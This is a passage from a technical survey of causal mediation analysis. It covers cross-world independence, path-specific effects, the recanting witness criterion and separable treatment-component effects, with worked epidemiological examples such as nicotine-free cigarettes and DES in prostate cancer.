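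The review, like many papers, calls the fourth condition "cross-world independence", which conflates two assumptions. The absence of a treatment-affected confounder concerns the arrows in the graph, and it implies cross-world independence only if the noise terms are also independent. In the 0.06 example, the drug affects no confounder, and within each arm of the trial aspirin use is unrelated to how patients would respond to aspirin, yet step 2 fails. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* avoids the conflation by listing the independence of M(a') and Y(a, m) as a separate requirement.

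The fourth condition can be hard to satisfy even in its graphical form. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, a 2026 study of cardiac arrest outside hospital, examines how much of the benefit of bystander resuscitation comes through restarting the heart before the patient reaches hospital. The patient's initial heart rhythm is an obvious variable to adjust for, but crews record it after compressions have begun, which may have changed it. The study therefore presents its rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound.

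In 2010 Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and Teppei Yamamoto proposed a compact version of the requirements, sequential ignorability. For all treatment values a and a' and every m,

{Y(a', m), M(a)} is independent of A, given C

Y(a', m) is independent of M(a), given A and C

The first line is the assumption that treatment is as good as random among people with the same covariates. The second is the assumption that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same covariates and treatment. Because a and a' may differ, the second line includes cross-world independence.

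Pearl argued in 2014 that these conditions are stricter than necessary. His version requires covariates C, unaffected by the treatment, that make M(a) and Y(a', m) independent. Beyond this, it requires only that the effect of A on M and the joint effect of A and M on Y be identifiable at each level of C, by any method. The analyst can adjust for different covariates for each effect, or use methods other than adjustment, such as measuring a variable that lies between treatment and mediator.

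Sequential ignorability requires a single set of covariates to remove all the confounding, and this requirement can fail. In one of Pearl's graphs, one covariate removes the confounding between treatment and mediator, and another removes the confounding between these two and the outcome. Adjusting for both at once creates new confounding between treatment and mediator. Each covariate shares hidden causes with other variables, and those hidden causes become associated among people with equal values of both covariates, much as the programme became associated with diligence among students with equal homework.

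In a comment published with Pearl's article, Imai, Keele, Dustin Tingley and Yamamoto showed that the two sets of conditions are equivalent when the treatment is randomized. They accepted that the conditions can differ in observational studies, but doubted that social scientists often know the structure of confounding precisely enough to benefit. They thought leaving out a real confounder was usually the greater danger, so they advised researchers to adjust for all pretreatment covariates by default and report how the estimates change under other plausible graphs. This advice seems sensible, but the dispute concerns only the ordinary kinds of confounding. Both sides also assume cross-world independence. Pearl notes that no experimental design can ensure it, so it has to hold naturally in the population.

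### Whether natural effects correspond to any policy

Critics of natural effects have objected both to this assumption and to the effects themselves. Thomas Richardson, Robins and Pearl debated the assumption on Pearl's blog in 2010, in *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations*. Richardson and Robins opened by asking whether analysts should rely on assumptions that no randomized trial could confirm, even in principle. They also held that a counterfactual becomes precise only when someone describes the intervention it stands for, even a hypothetical one. Pearl replied that counterfactuals get their meaning from the laws of nature, before anyone has a particular intervention in mind. Newton could attribute the tides to the moon without considering how to move it. Richardson answered that he and Robins objected to untestable assumptions, not to counterfactuals, and that they knew of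 few settings in epidemiology or social science where anyone knows enough to justify such an assumption. Pearl made a better argument in 2014, that assuming cross-world independence is not substantially different from assuming no common causes, as researchers routinely do. But a randomized trial could check the assumption of no common causes for a total effect.

Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, question whether natural effects are useful even when the assumptions hold. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and so have more mammograms, which find more breast cancers. A health authority can order mammograms for a defined group of women, but according to Naimi and colleagues, no intervention could give each untreated woman the screening she would have had on hormones. They conclude that natural effects cannot guide policy and that epidemiologists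 may do better to estimate controlled direct effects.

Two months later Pearl answered a similar complaint from another researcher, who found it "magical" to change a treatment while keeping the mediator where it was. In *Who Needs Causal Mediation?* (2014) he considers a drug that lowers cholesterol and may also help recovery in other ways. The definition holds each patient's cholesterol at its level before treatment, but only in the model. Practical decisions sometimes require the natural direct effect. If a cheaper version of the drug is identical except that it does not lower cholesterol, its benefit is the natural direct effect of the original. A controlled effect would not measure this benefit, because it sets every patient's cholesterol to the same level, and patients on the cheaper drug would have different levels.

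The same reasoning weakens the mammography example. Suppose extra visits are the only reason hormones change screening. If doctors prescribed hormones without scheduling those visits, women on hormones would have about the same screening as they would have had without them, and the natural direct effect would predict the number of diagnoses. Naimi and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They argue that anyone who explains how to freeze a mediator introduces a new variable, here the extra visits, and sets it to a fixed value, which makes the result a controlled direct effect in a larger graph. Robins and Richardson prove this for one of Pearl's scenarios. Both sides can therefore accept the cheaper drug as a policy question. They still disagree about cases in which nobody can name such a variable. Pearl would report a natural effect in those cases as an account of the mechanism, and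 Naimi and colleagues would not.

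## Effects along chosen paths and the recanting witness, 2001 to 2005

Natural effects divide the paths from treatment to outcome into those that pass through the mediator and those that don't. A graph with more variables has more paths and more ways to group them. Pearl's 2001 paper also defines an effect for any chosen set of paths.

### Blocking arrows instead of fixing variables

Suppose that the treatment A affects L and M, that L affects M and Y, and that M affects Y. Pearl uses a graph of this shape to ask how much of A's effect on Y travels along A→L→M→Y and no other path. Holding L or M constant would not answer this, because both must change for the effect to get through. Pearl instead changes what individual arrows transmit. The arrows A→M and L→Y are not on the chosen path, so they go on transmitting the values from the baseline, A = 0. The other arrows work as usual:

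L = f_L(A, ε_L),  M = f_M(0, L, ε_M),  Y = f_Y(L(0), M, ε_Y)

To define a path-specific effect, the analyst chooses which arrows to leave open and blocks the others. Each equation keeps its form and its noise term, but the input along each blocked arrow is the value the parent would have had under the baseline treatment. The path-specific effect is the total effect of A on Y in this modified model.

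Substituting the equations into each other turns the definition into a nested counterfactual. With A = 1, L becomes L(1), M becomes M(0, L(1)), and the outcome is Y(L(0), M(0, L(1))). With A = 0, every arrow carries its baseline value and the outcome is Y(0). The effect along A→L→M→Y is the average difference between these two outcomes.

Pearl noted that data cannot determine this effect even if all the noise terms are independent. He left open the question of which choices of paths give identifiable effects, and hoped that "inquisitive readers" would solve it.

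### The recanting witness

Four years later, *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) solved the problem for graphs without hidden common causes. Its example is AZT (A), a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia (P) and severe headaches (H). Pneumonia leads to treatment with antibiotics (B), and headaches lead patients to take painkillers (K). Survival (Y) depends directly on AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

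A researcher might suspect that antibiotics interact badly with AZT. One way to study this is to compare the total effect of AZT with its effect when the arrow B→Y is blocked, so that antibiotics affect survival as if the patient had never taken AZT. The same researcher could ask about painkillers by blocking K→Y. The two nested counterfactuals look much alike:

Antibiotics at baseline: Y(1, P(1), B(P(0)), K(H(1)))

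Painkillers at baseline: Y(1, P(1), B(P(1)), K(H(0)))

Only the one for painkillers is identifiable. It combines a patient's headaches without AZT with the same patient's pneumonia on AZT. These are different variables, and the independent-error model makes them independent, so separate experiments can supply the two pieces:

P(Y = y) = Σ_h P(Y(A = 1, H = h) = y) P(H(0) = h)

The counterfactual for antibiotics depends on the patient's pneumonia status both with and without AZT. For example, some patients get pneumonia only on AZT, and in this counterfactual they have pneumonia but don't get the antibiotics for it. Predicting survival requires knowing how common such patients are, but no trial can observe one patient's pneumonia status under both treatments.

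The general criterion looks for this conflict in the graph. Call a path blocked if at least one of its arrows is blocked, and open otherwise. A variable R other than the treatment is a recanting witness if there is

- an open path from the treatment to R,
- an open path from R to the outcome, and
- a blocked path from R to the outcome.

Pneumonia is a recanting witness when B→Y is blocked, because A→P and P→Y are open but P→B→Y is not. The name compares the variable to a witness who changes her story, since it must take its value under the new treatment on one path and its value under the baseline treatment on another. Headaches have only one path to survival, so they cannot be a recanting witness.

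Avin and colleagues' Theorem 4 states that if there is a recanting witness, the effect cannot be determined even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. Their Theorem 5 states that if there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent, those results determine the effect. When every variable is measured, observational data are enough, because the g-formula gives the experimental results. With hidden common causes, the absence of a recanting witness is still necessary but not sufficient, and a complete criterion for that case came only in 2013.

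### Why identifiable effects block only arrows that leave the treatment

The proof uses two rules that change which arrows are blocked without changing the effect. Under rule R1, if every arrow out of a variable V is blocked, one can open them all and block every arrow into V instead, because V's children receive V's baseline value either way. Under rule R2, if every path from the treatment to a blocked arrow contains an earlier block, one can open the later arrow, because the variable it starts from already has its baseline value.

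In the painkiller question, R1 moves the block from K→Y to H→K and then to A→H, an arrow that leaves the treatment. In the antibiotics question, R1 moves the block from B→Y to P→B but can move it no further because P→Y is open.

The same thing happens in any graph. If neither rule applies any longer but some variable other than the treatment still has a blocked arrow leaving it, let R be the last such variable in causal order. Since R2 does not apply, there is an open path from the treatment to R. Since R1 does not apply, R also has an open arrow leaving it, and the path from there to the outcome is open because no later variable has a blocked arrow. So R is a recanting witness. The rules neither create nor remove witnesses, so if there was none at the start, every remaining block is on an arrow that leaves the treatment.

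The treatment is then the only variable that passes two different values to its children. Every other variable takes a single value, so two counterfactuals of the same variable, such as P(0) and P(1), never have to appear together. If the noise terms are independent, the probability of the nested counterfactual is a product with one factor per variable.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, describe these effects as edge interventions, which can send a different value of A along each outgoing arrow. They recommend using them only where one can at least imagine giving just the part of a treatment that acts through a particular arrow, as nicotine-free cigarettes might do for smoking.

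Take the graph with arrows A→L, A→M, A→Y, L→M, L→Y and M→Y, and let a_L, a_M and a_Y be the values sent along the three arrows out of A. Under the independent-error model, the outcome has the distribution

P(Y = y) = Σ_l Σ_m P(y | a_Y, l, m) P(m | a_M, l) P(l | a_L)

This is the edge g-formula. If the three values are equal, it reduces to the ordinary g-formula. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also consider path interventions, which assign a value of A to each whole path, and they show which causal model each kind of intervention needs:

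| What receives its own value of A | Identifiable under the single-world model | Identifiable under the independent-error model |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment as a whole | Yes | Yes |
| Each arrow out of the treatment | Only if the values agree | Yes |
| Each path to the outcome | Only if the values agree | Only if paths with the same first arrow get the same value |

The last entry is the recanting witness criterion in a form that is easier to check. If an open path and a blocked path start with the same arrow, the variable at the end of that arrow is a recanting witness. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) still uses this version. It calls the conflict "edge inconsistency" and uses the edge g-formula to identify effects that don't have it.

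### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

To prove Theorem 4, Avin and colleagues construct two models that give the same results in every experiment but have different path-specific effects. The graph has the edges A→L, L→M, L→Y and M→Y, and is the smallest one with a recanting witness. In both models, M equals L, and Y is 1 if L is 1, M is 1, or a fair coin lands heads. The noise term for L takes three values, each with probability 1/3, and the models differ only in how L responds to the treatment at each value.

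The effect of interest runs along the path A→L→M→Y, with L→Y blocked. At baseline, L and M both equal L(0). When A changes to 1, M changes to L(1), but Y still receives L(0) through the arrow L→Y. The table gives the probability that Y = 1 before and after this change.

| Noise value | Model I: L(0), L(1) | Model I: probability that Y = 1 | Model II: L(0), L(1) | Model II: probability that Y = 1 |
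|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, then 1 | 1, 1 | 1, then 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, then 1 | 1, 0 | 1, then 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, then 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, then 1/2 |
| Average | | 5/6, then 1 | | 5/6, then 5/6 |

The path-specific effect is therefore 1/6 in model I and 0 in model II.

No experiment can reveal the difference. In both models, L = 1 for two thirds of people if A is set to 0 and for one third if A is set to 1. M and Y follow the same equations in both models, so a trial that sets any combination of A, L, M and Y gives the same results in each. The total effect of A is 2/3 − 5/6 = −1/6 in both. Even the stronger experiments that control each arrow separately would not reveal the difference, because each person's L still responds to only one value of A at a time.

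The path changes the outcome only for people whose L would rise from 0 to 1, and for them it raises the probability that Y = 1 from 1/2 to 1. So the effect is half their share of the population, which is a third in model I and zero in model II. Experiments do not show which values of L(0) and L(1) occur together in the same person.

The result extends to every graph with a recanting witness. Avin and colleagues first apply the two rules, then open all the blocked arrows except one that leaves a witness. They show that opening them cannot make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. They then combine the equations of the intermediate variables until only this small graph is left. If the effect in the small graph is not identifiable, the original effect was not identifiable either.

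### When the treatment affects a confounder

The most common recanting witness in practice is a confounder affected by the treatment. Steen and Vansteelandt use the example of a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job search workshops and sent a booklet of tips to another 552. The workshops (A) may increase people's confidence in their own abilities (L), which may help them find work (M) and may also protect them from depression (Y) in ways that don't depend on finding work. The workshops may also affect employment and depression without changing confidence. The graph for this example is the one with all six arrows used for the edge g-formula above.

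The natural indirect effect through employment (M) includes A→M→Y and A→L→M→Y but not A→L→Y. Both paths through confidence (L) start with the same arrow, and the effect includes only one of them, so L is a recanting witness. Steen and Vansteelandt explain why ordinary adjustment does not solve the problem. Ignoring confidence leaves the relationship between employment and depression (Y) confounded, but adjusting for it removes A→L→M→Y, which is part of the effect.

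Each of the four paths from A to Y can be open or blocked, which gives 16 combinations. The effect is identifiable in the eight where the two paths through L are both open or both blocked. The table lists the most important combinations, each with the counterfactual to compare with Y(0).

| Open paths | Counterfactual | Identifiable with independent noise? |
|---|---|---|
| A→Y | Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))) | Yes |
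| A→M→Y | Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) | Yes |
| A→L→Y and A→L→M→Y | Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(1))) | Yes |
| A→L→Y | Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(0))) | No |
| A→L→M→Y | Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(1))) | No |
| A→M→Y and A→L→M→Y (natural indirect effect) | Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(1))) | No |
| A→Y and A→L→Y (natural direct effect) | Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0))) | No |

The same obstacle appears when researchers split the total effect by switching one path at a time from treatment to baseline. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) switches A→Y, then A→L→Y, then A→L→M→Y and finally A→M→Y. After the second switch, L would have to respond to baseline along A→L→Y and to treatment along A→L→M→Y. The contributions of these two paths therefore cannot be identified separately, but their sum can.

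The effect along A→M→Y alone is often the most useful one that survives. It is the part of the workshops' effect that comes from helping people find work in ways other than raising their confidence. Some researchers call it the partial or semi-natural indirect effect. Setting a_M to 1 and the other two values to 0 in the edge g-formula, and subtracting the baseline average, gives

Σ_l Σ_m E[Y | A = 0, l, m] {P(m | A = 1, l) − P(m | A = 0, l)} P(l | A = 0)

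Suppose that 40 percent of people have high confidence with the booklet and 60 percent with the workshops. Among people with low confidence, the workshops raise employment from 30 to 40 percent, and having a job lowers the risk of depression by 20 percentage points. Among people with high confidence, the workshops raise employment from 50 to 70 percent, and having a job lowers the risk by 10 points. The effect along A→M→Y is then a reduction of 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

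Recent papers often call L a recanting witness even when they study this effect. L is not one here by Avin and colleagues' definition, because A→L is blocked. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) both call it one, but they define the effect differently. The first keeps L at its value without treatment, as in the formula above, and the second keeps it at its value with treatment. The two effects can differ if M's effect on the outcome depends on L.

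### What extra assumptions buy

To get the natural indirect effect as well, an analyst has to assume something about how L(0) and L(1) pair up. The missing average is

E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(1)))] = Σ_l Σ_l' Σ_m E[Y | A = 0, l, m] P(m | A = 1, l') P(L(0) = l, L(1) = l')

and only the last factor is unknown. Robins and Richardson discuss two assumptions that would supply it.

One assumption is that L(0) and L(1) are independent. The last factor then becomes P(l | A = 0) P(l' | A = 1), and data determine both parts. Independence could hold if L had completely separate causes with and without the treatment. It fails if any trait affects L in both cases. For example, an optimistic temperament would probably raise confidence whether a person got the workshops or the booklet.

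The other assumption, rank preservation, is that the treatment may change everyone's L but not how people rank on it. If L is continuous, a person at the 30th percentile without the treatment would also be at the 30th percentile with it. The analyst can then work out each person's L(1) from L(0) by matching percentiles between the two arms of a trial. For a binary L, the closest equivalent is to assume that the treatment changes L in only one direction.

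A linear model implies rank preservation. If L = αA + ε_L, then L(1) = L(0) + α for everyone, so L(0) determines L(1). This is why Wright's rule can give an effect for A→L→M→Y when the general theory cannot. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that in linear models with independent, normally distributed noise, even path interventions that conflict at a recanting witness are identifiable. Robins and Richardson note that rank preservation is enough to identify the natural direct effect in this graph, even without linearity.

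These assumptions give different answers from the same data. In the example of models I and II, one third of people have L(0) = 0 and one third have L(1) = 1. If the two values are independent, the treatment raises L in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of people, and the effect along A→L→M→Y is 1/18. If the treatment never raises L, the effect is 0, as in model II. Neither assumption restricts the distribution of the observed variables, so no data can support one over the other. Robins and Richardson therefore advise against "blithely adopting such assumptions" just to make an effect identifiable.

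How much the assumed pairing of L(0) and L(1) matters depends on the case. In the workshop illustration, the natural indirect effect is a reduction of 3.2 points in the risk of depression if the workshops lower nobody's confidence, and about 3.7 points if L(0) and L(1) are independent. Every possible pairing gives a reduction between 3.2 and 4.4 points, so the data narrow the range of the effect considerably, although they do not determine it. The pairing matters here only because a job protects people with low confidence more than people with high confidence. If a job lowered everyone's risk by the same amount, the average effect would not depend on the pairing. Unlike an assumption about the pairing, the average version of this condition could be checked in a trial that set both confidence and employment, if such a trial were possible.

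### What a path-specific effect means

Models I and II predict the same result for every experiment but assign different effects to a path, which raises the question of what that difference means. Philosophers had a similar argument about Hesslow's birth-control pill, which promotes thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and prevents it by preventing pregnancy. Many held that a cause raises the probability of its effect among people who are alike in all other relevant respects. In any such group, the pill either raises the probability of thrombosis, lowers it or leaves it the same. Ellery Eells concluded that there is no population in which the pill is relevant to thrombosis in two ways.

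Nancy Cartwright wanted to keep both influences. She proposed holding pregnancy fixed for the women in whom the pill did not actually prevent it. Eells objected with an example in which a call makes the phone ring, and someone answer, 90 percent of the time, and a device sometimes makes the phone ring at random. In one series of calls, the device happens to ring the phone every time, independently of the caller. Cartwright's rule would hold the ringing fixed and imply that calling has no influence on whether anyone answers, although it normally does.

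Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, argues that both sides should have looked for the two influences in what would happen to the same person under different conditions, rather than in differences between people. On his account, a path-specific effect is how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if only that path transmitted the change. Giving each woman the pregnancy status she would have had without the pill overrides the pill's influence on pregnancy, but pregnancy still takes the value its usual equation would give if she had not taken the pill. The result is therefore informative about the total effect in ordinary women, for whom no path is blocked.

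On this view, pure and total effects differ because they start from different defaults, one suited to a woman who does not take the pill and the other to a woman who does. Weinberger also thinks it is misleading to treat path-specific effects as shares of the overall effect, because the paths can interact.

For Weinberger, then, models I and II differ in how individual people would respond, and this difference is real even if no experiment can detect it. The same problem could arise with the pill. Weinberger's analysis does not require measuring the blood chemical, but it does require assuming that the chemical does not affect pregnancy. If it did, the chemical would be a recanting witness for the pill's effect through pregnancy. That effect would mean the same thing as before, but measuring the chemical would not be enough to identify it.

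## Splitting the treatment into separable parts, from 2010

Even for effects without a recanting witness, identification has so far relied on the assumption that the noise terms are independent, which no experiment on the variables in the graph can confirm. In 2010 Robins and Richardson showed that some of these effects can be identified without that assumption. They noticed that Pearl justified natural effects with examples of altering the treatment itself, such as removing the nicotine from cigarettes. Researchers could test an altered treatment in an experiment, unlike a nested counterfactual.

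### Two counterfactual models for one graph

Consider a trial that randomly assigns smokers to quit (A = 0) or to go on smoking (A = 1), and then records hypertension (M) and heart attacks (Y). Suppose that everyone complies. The graph has the arrows A→M, M→Y and A→Y. Two counterfactual models go with it, and in both of them the assignment is independent of all the counterfactuals. The single-world model adds that, for every m,

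Y(1, m) is independent of M(1), and Y(0, m) is independent of M(0).

The independent-error model includes these conditions and also implies that

Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), and Y(0, m) is independent of M(1).

Each single-world condition concerns people under one smoking status, so an experiment could check it. Researchers would have to assign both smoking and hypertension, then compare the heart attack rate among people assigned to both with the rate among smokers who developed hypertension on their own. A difference would reveal a common cause of M and Y and refute both models. The extra conditions of the independent-error model relate a person's blood pressure after quitting to the same person's heart attack risk as a smoker, and no trial arm contains both.

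Two researchers can therefore agree about the result of every experiment on smoking and hypertension and still disagree about whether the natural direct effect is identifiable, because it is identifiable only under the independent-error model. Robins and Richardson do not claim that this difference between the models cleanly separates science from speculation. The experiments that would test the single-world model may be impossible or unethical, and even a feasible one relies on further assumptions, such as that its participants resemble the population of interest.

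### The nicotine-free cigarette

Suppose nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale next year, and we want to use the trial to predict how many smokers would have heart attacks if they all switched. Suppose also that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. People who switched would then have the blood pressure of people who had quit, but would still inhale everything else. Their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)), the nested counterfactual in the natural direct effect.

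Robins and Richardson add the ingredients to the graph. Let N be nicotine and O the other components of cigarettes. The arrows are now A→N, A→O, N→M, O→Y and M→Y. In the trial N = O = A, because everyone gets both or neither. The new cigarette sets N = 0 and O = 1, and the g-formula for this graph gives

P(Y(N=0, O=1) = y)

(1) = Σ_m P(y | O = 1, m) P(m | N = 0)

(2) = Σ_m P(y | O = 1, N = 1, m) P(m | N = 0, O = 0)

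(3) = Σ_m P(y | A = 1, m) P(m | A = 0)

Step 1 uses the probability of each variable given its parents. The parents of Y are only O and M because there is no arrow N→Y, and the only parent of M is N because there is no arrow O→M. Step 2 also conditions each factor on the other component, which changes nothing because those arrows are missing. Step 3 holds because N, O and A are equal in the data. The result is the term that the mediation formula gives for Y(1, M(0)), but the derivation does not combine counterfactuals from different worlds.

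This is surprising because nobody in the trial smoked a nicotine-free cigarette, and normally one cannot predict the effect of a combination that never occurs in the data. If there were also an arrow O→M, the formula would contain P(m | N = 0, O = 1), which cannot be estimated from the trial data.

Once the cigarettes exist, researchers can also test the prediction by assigning them at random and counting the heart attacks. Similarly, a trial of a headache-free version of the earlier drug would show if the prediction was wrong, which no trial of the original drug and aspirin could do.

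Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, turn this into a theory of mediation that does not need nested counterfactuals at all. They imagine a trial with four arms, one for each combination of N and O. The existing trial already provides the arms with both components and with neither. Two conditions are enough to predict the arm with N = 0 and O = 1:

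- Without nicotine, hypertension is equally common whether or not people get the other components.
- Among people who get the other components and have the same M, heart attacks are equally common with and without nicotine.

The four-arm trial would test both conditions. Neither condition requires setting the mediator M, which helps when it is unclear what setting M would mean. When the conditions hold, Robins and colleagues call the effects of the components separable, a term they take from work on survival. Only one component needs to be real, because the original treatment can stand in for the other.

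N and O have to be real components of the treatment. Defining them as two copies of A would make the data satisfy every independence in the expanded graph, simply because the three variables would be identical. The evidence for the missing arrows therefore has to come from outside the data, in this case from what is known about nicotine and smoke.

### Confounding that appears only in the missing arm

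The derivation also assumes that hypertension and heart attacks have no hidden common cause among people with N = 0 and O = 1, and the trial contains no such people. Robins and Richardson describe how a common cause could operate only in this group. Suppose the body produces a substance U that lowers blood pressure by binding to receptors in the neck. Nicotine occupies all these receptors, so U does not affect ordinary smokers' blood pressure. U also damages the heart's arteries, but only through a protein that appears in them when people inhale tar.

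| Exposure | Does U affect hypertension? | Does U affect the heart's arteries? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component (people who quit) | Yes | No |
| Both components (ordinary smokers) | No | Yes |
| Nicotine only | No | No |
| Other components only (nicotine-free cigarettes) | Yes | Yes |

To see how this can mislead, suppose half of all people have U. Without nicotine, hypertension develops in 10 percent of people with U and 50 percent of people without it. Among people who inhale tar, the risk of a heart attack is 50 percent for those with both U and hypertension, and 10 percent for everyone else. In the trial, 30 percent of the people who quit would have hypertension, and heart attacks would occur in 30 percent of smokers with hypertension and 10 percent of smokers without it. The mediation formula predicts heart attacks in 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 percent of people on nicotine-free cigarettes.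 The true figure is 12 percent, because without nicotine, hypertension is less common in people with U, for whom it is most dangerous.

A trial that assigned smoking and hypertension would not reveal the problem, because U causes no confounding among smokers or among people who have quit. So the single-world model, unlike the independent-error model, is correct for the original graph. The average of Y(0, M(1)), which corresponds to nicotine alone, can still be identified because U affects neither variable in that case.

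Robins had written in 2003 that it was hard to construct realistic cases in which one of the two models holds and the other does not, and he and Richardson leave readers to judge whether this example is realistic. Robins and colleagues later found a more convincing example, in which ordinary features of study design produce the same pattern. The example has two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in a poor region. In one, a randomized trial (A = 1), researchers assign the drug. In the other, an observational study (A = 0), they record who chose to take it, since local shops sell it. M is whether a person took ivermectin, and Y is whether the person has poor vision nine months later. The drug kills larvae in the eye, which can set off an immune reaction that damages sight, so the trial gives its participants, but nobody else, access to a clinic that offers immunosuppressive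 drugs. A fire later destroys the records of who received them.

Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical treatment, and nobody measures this inclination. In the observational study, it affects who takes ivermectin, but it has no other effect on vision because there is no clinic. In the trial, it affects who accepts treatment at the clinic, but not who gets ivermectin. It therefore does not confound M and Y in either study, and the data correctly show what the clinic would achieve if everyone took ivermectin, or if no one did.

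The natural direct effect is what the clinic would achieve if people decided for themselves whether to take ivermectin. Their inclination would then influence both decisions, and the mediation formula would generally give the wrong answer. An analyst could not detect this from data on A, M and Y, even after a further trial that assigned both A and M. Opening a clinic to people who choose their own treatment would show whether the formula was right. Robins and colleagues conclude that it is neither true nor false that A→M, M→Y and A→Y are the only arrows needed here until someone specifies which counterfactual model the graph represents.

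### One component for each arrow

In a larger graph, one can give each arrow out of the treatment A its own component. For each child C of A, the arrow A→C becomes A→A_C→C, and A_C equals A in the data. If A has p children, there are 2^p ways to set the components to 0 or 1. When the single-world model holds for this expanded graph and all variables are measured, the original data identify the effects of all 2^p combinations. Edge interventions define the same effects, but here each is the result of an ordinary experiment on parts of the treatment. The approach becomes less realistic as p grows, since each component must affect only one child of A.

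With only two components, the answer depends on which of them affects each child. Suppose that smoking also affects L, a common cause of hypertension and heart attacks. There are three possibilities for what nicotine-free cigarettes would do:

| What affects L | Counterfactual equal to Y(N=0, O=1) | Identifiable from the smoking trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine only | Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))) | Yes |
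| Other components only | Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1))) | Yes |
| Both | None | No |

In the two identifiable cases, the edge g-formula gives the distribution of the outcome with a_Y = 1 and a_M = 0, and with a_L = 0 if nicotine affects L or a_L = 1 if the other components do. The two versions usually give different predictions, so a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could help decide between them. Both counterfactuals can also describe real experiments at once, for example if tar is the only component that affects L. Removing both nicotine and tar then produces Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))), and removing nicotine alone produces Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1))).

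If nicotine and the other components both affect L, people on nicotine-free cigarettes may have a value of L that they would not have if they smoked ordinary cigarettes or quit. Predicting their outcomes requires P(l | N = 0, O = 1), which cannot be estimated from the trial. In the expanded graph, a recanting witness is a child shared by two components that take different values. Robins and colleagues prove that, with all variables measured, the two existing arms determine the two missing ones if and only if the components share no child.

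In that case, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still measure something useful, but not the natural direct effect. That effect requires Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0))), in which the same person has two values of L, and no way of dividing up the cigarette produces that combination. Hidden confounding of M and Y is a lesser obstacle, because a trial that assigns N and O separately measures the natural direct effect despite it, as long as N and O have no effects except along their own arrows.

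### Deaths from other causes

Separable effects have been particularly useful in studies of survival, where natural effects can be hard even to define. If a patient would have died early without treatment, there is no later value of M(0) to combine with the treatment. Vanessa Didelez showed in 2019 that the effects of treatment components still make sense in such settings. In *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019), Stensrud, Young and colleagues extended the idea to competing events, which prevent the outcome of interest from occurring.

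They begin with an invented trial of a prostate cancer treatment with 1,000 patients in each arm. After three years, 100 treated patients and 200 untreated ones have died of prostate cancer, while 150 treated patients and 50 untreated ones have died of other causes. The treatment seems to prevent deaths from prostate cancer, but it might only be killing patients in other ways before they would have died of the cancer.

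One traditional approach is to estimate the treatment's effect on cancer deaths if nobody died of anything else, but no known intervention could prevent all other deaths. Another is to consider only patients who would avoid other causes of death with or without treatment, but nobody can tell which patients those are. Stensrud and colleagues instead divide the treatment into a component A_Y that acts on prostate cancer and a component A_D that acts on other causes of death. The separable direct effect is the effect of A_Y on cancer deaths with A_D held fixed. The separable indirect effect is the effect of A_D on cancer deaths with A_Y held fixed, and it arises only because people who die of other causes cannot die of cancer.

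Estimating these effects from an ordinary trial relies on assumptions called dismissible component conditions. Among patients who are still alive and have the same baseline traits, the risk of dying of prostate cancer in the next interval must not depend on A_D, and the risk of dying of something else must not depend on A_Y. An unmeasured common cause of both kinds of death, such as smoking, would violate these conditions. A trial that assigned the components separately could test the conditions, but the original trial can't.

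Their real example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), an oestrogen that slows prostate cancer by suppressing testosterone but also promotes blood clotting, which can cause fatal heart disease. A drug that only suppresses testosterone is easy to imagine, because castration and some newer drugs stop testosterone production without the same risk to the heart. The analysis compares 125 patients on high-dose DES with 127 on placebo, adjusting for age, daily activity, haemoglobin and previous cardiovascular disease.

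| Treatment | Estimated 3-year risk of death from prostate cancer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 0.14 | 0.08–0.20 |
| Hypothetical DES without its effect on other deaths | 0.15 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Placebo | 0.21 | 0.15–0.28 |

DES lowers the risk by 7 percentage points in total. Only 1 point comes from patients dying of other causes first, and the other 6 come from its action on the cancer. A second method, based on weighting, gives risks of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.23, and the same 1-point indirect effect. This suggests that DES's apparent benefit is not just a by-product of its harm, but the trial is small and the intervals are wide. The result also depends on whether four baseline traits account for everything that makes a patient prone to both kinds of death.

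The direct and indirect labels apply only if neither component affects a common cause of the two events. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the definitions to cases where a component does.

### Whether component effects measure mediation

Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, question whether a separable indirect effect measures mediation. Their test is that an indirect effect should be zero if, for every person, either the treatment does not change the mediator or the mediator does not change the outcome. The natural indirect effect always passes this test, but the separable indirect effect can fail it because the conditions that a four-arm trial could check concern only averages. For example, nicotine might directly harm some people's hearts and protect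 others', so that it seems to have no direct effect on average. Its overall effect on heart attacks could then differ from zero even if smoking caused no one's heart attack through hypertension.

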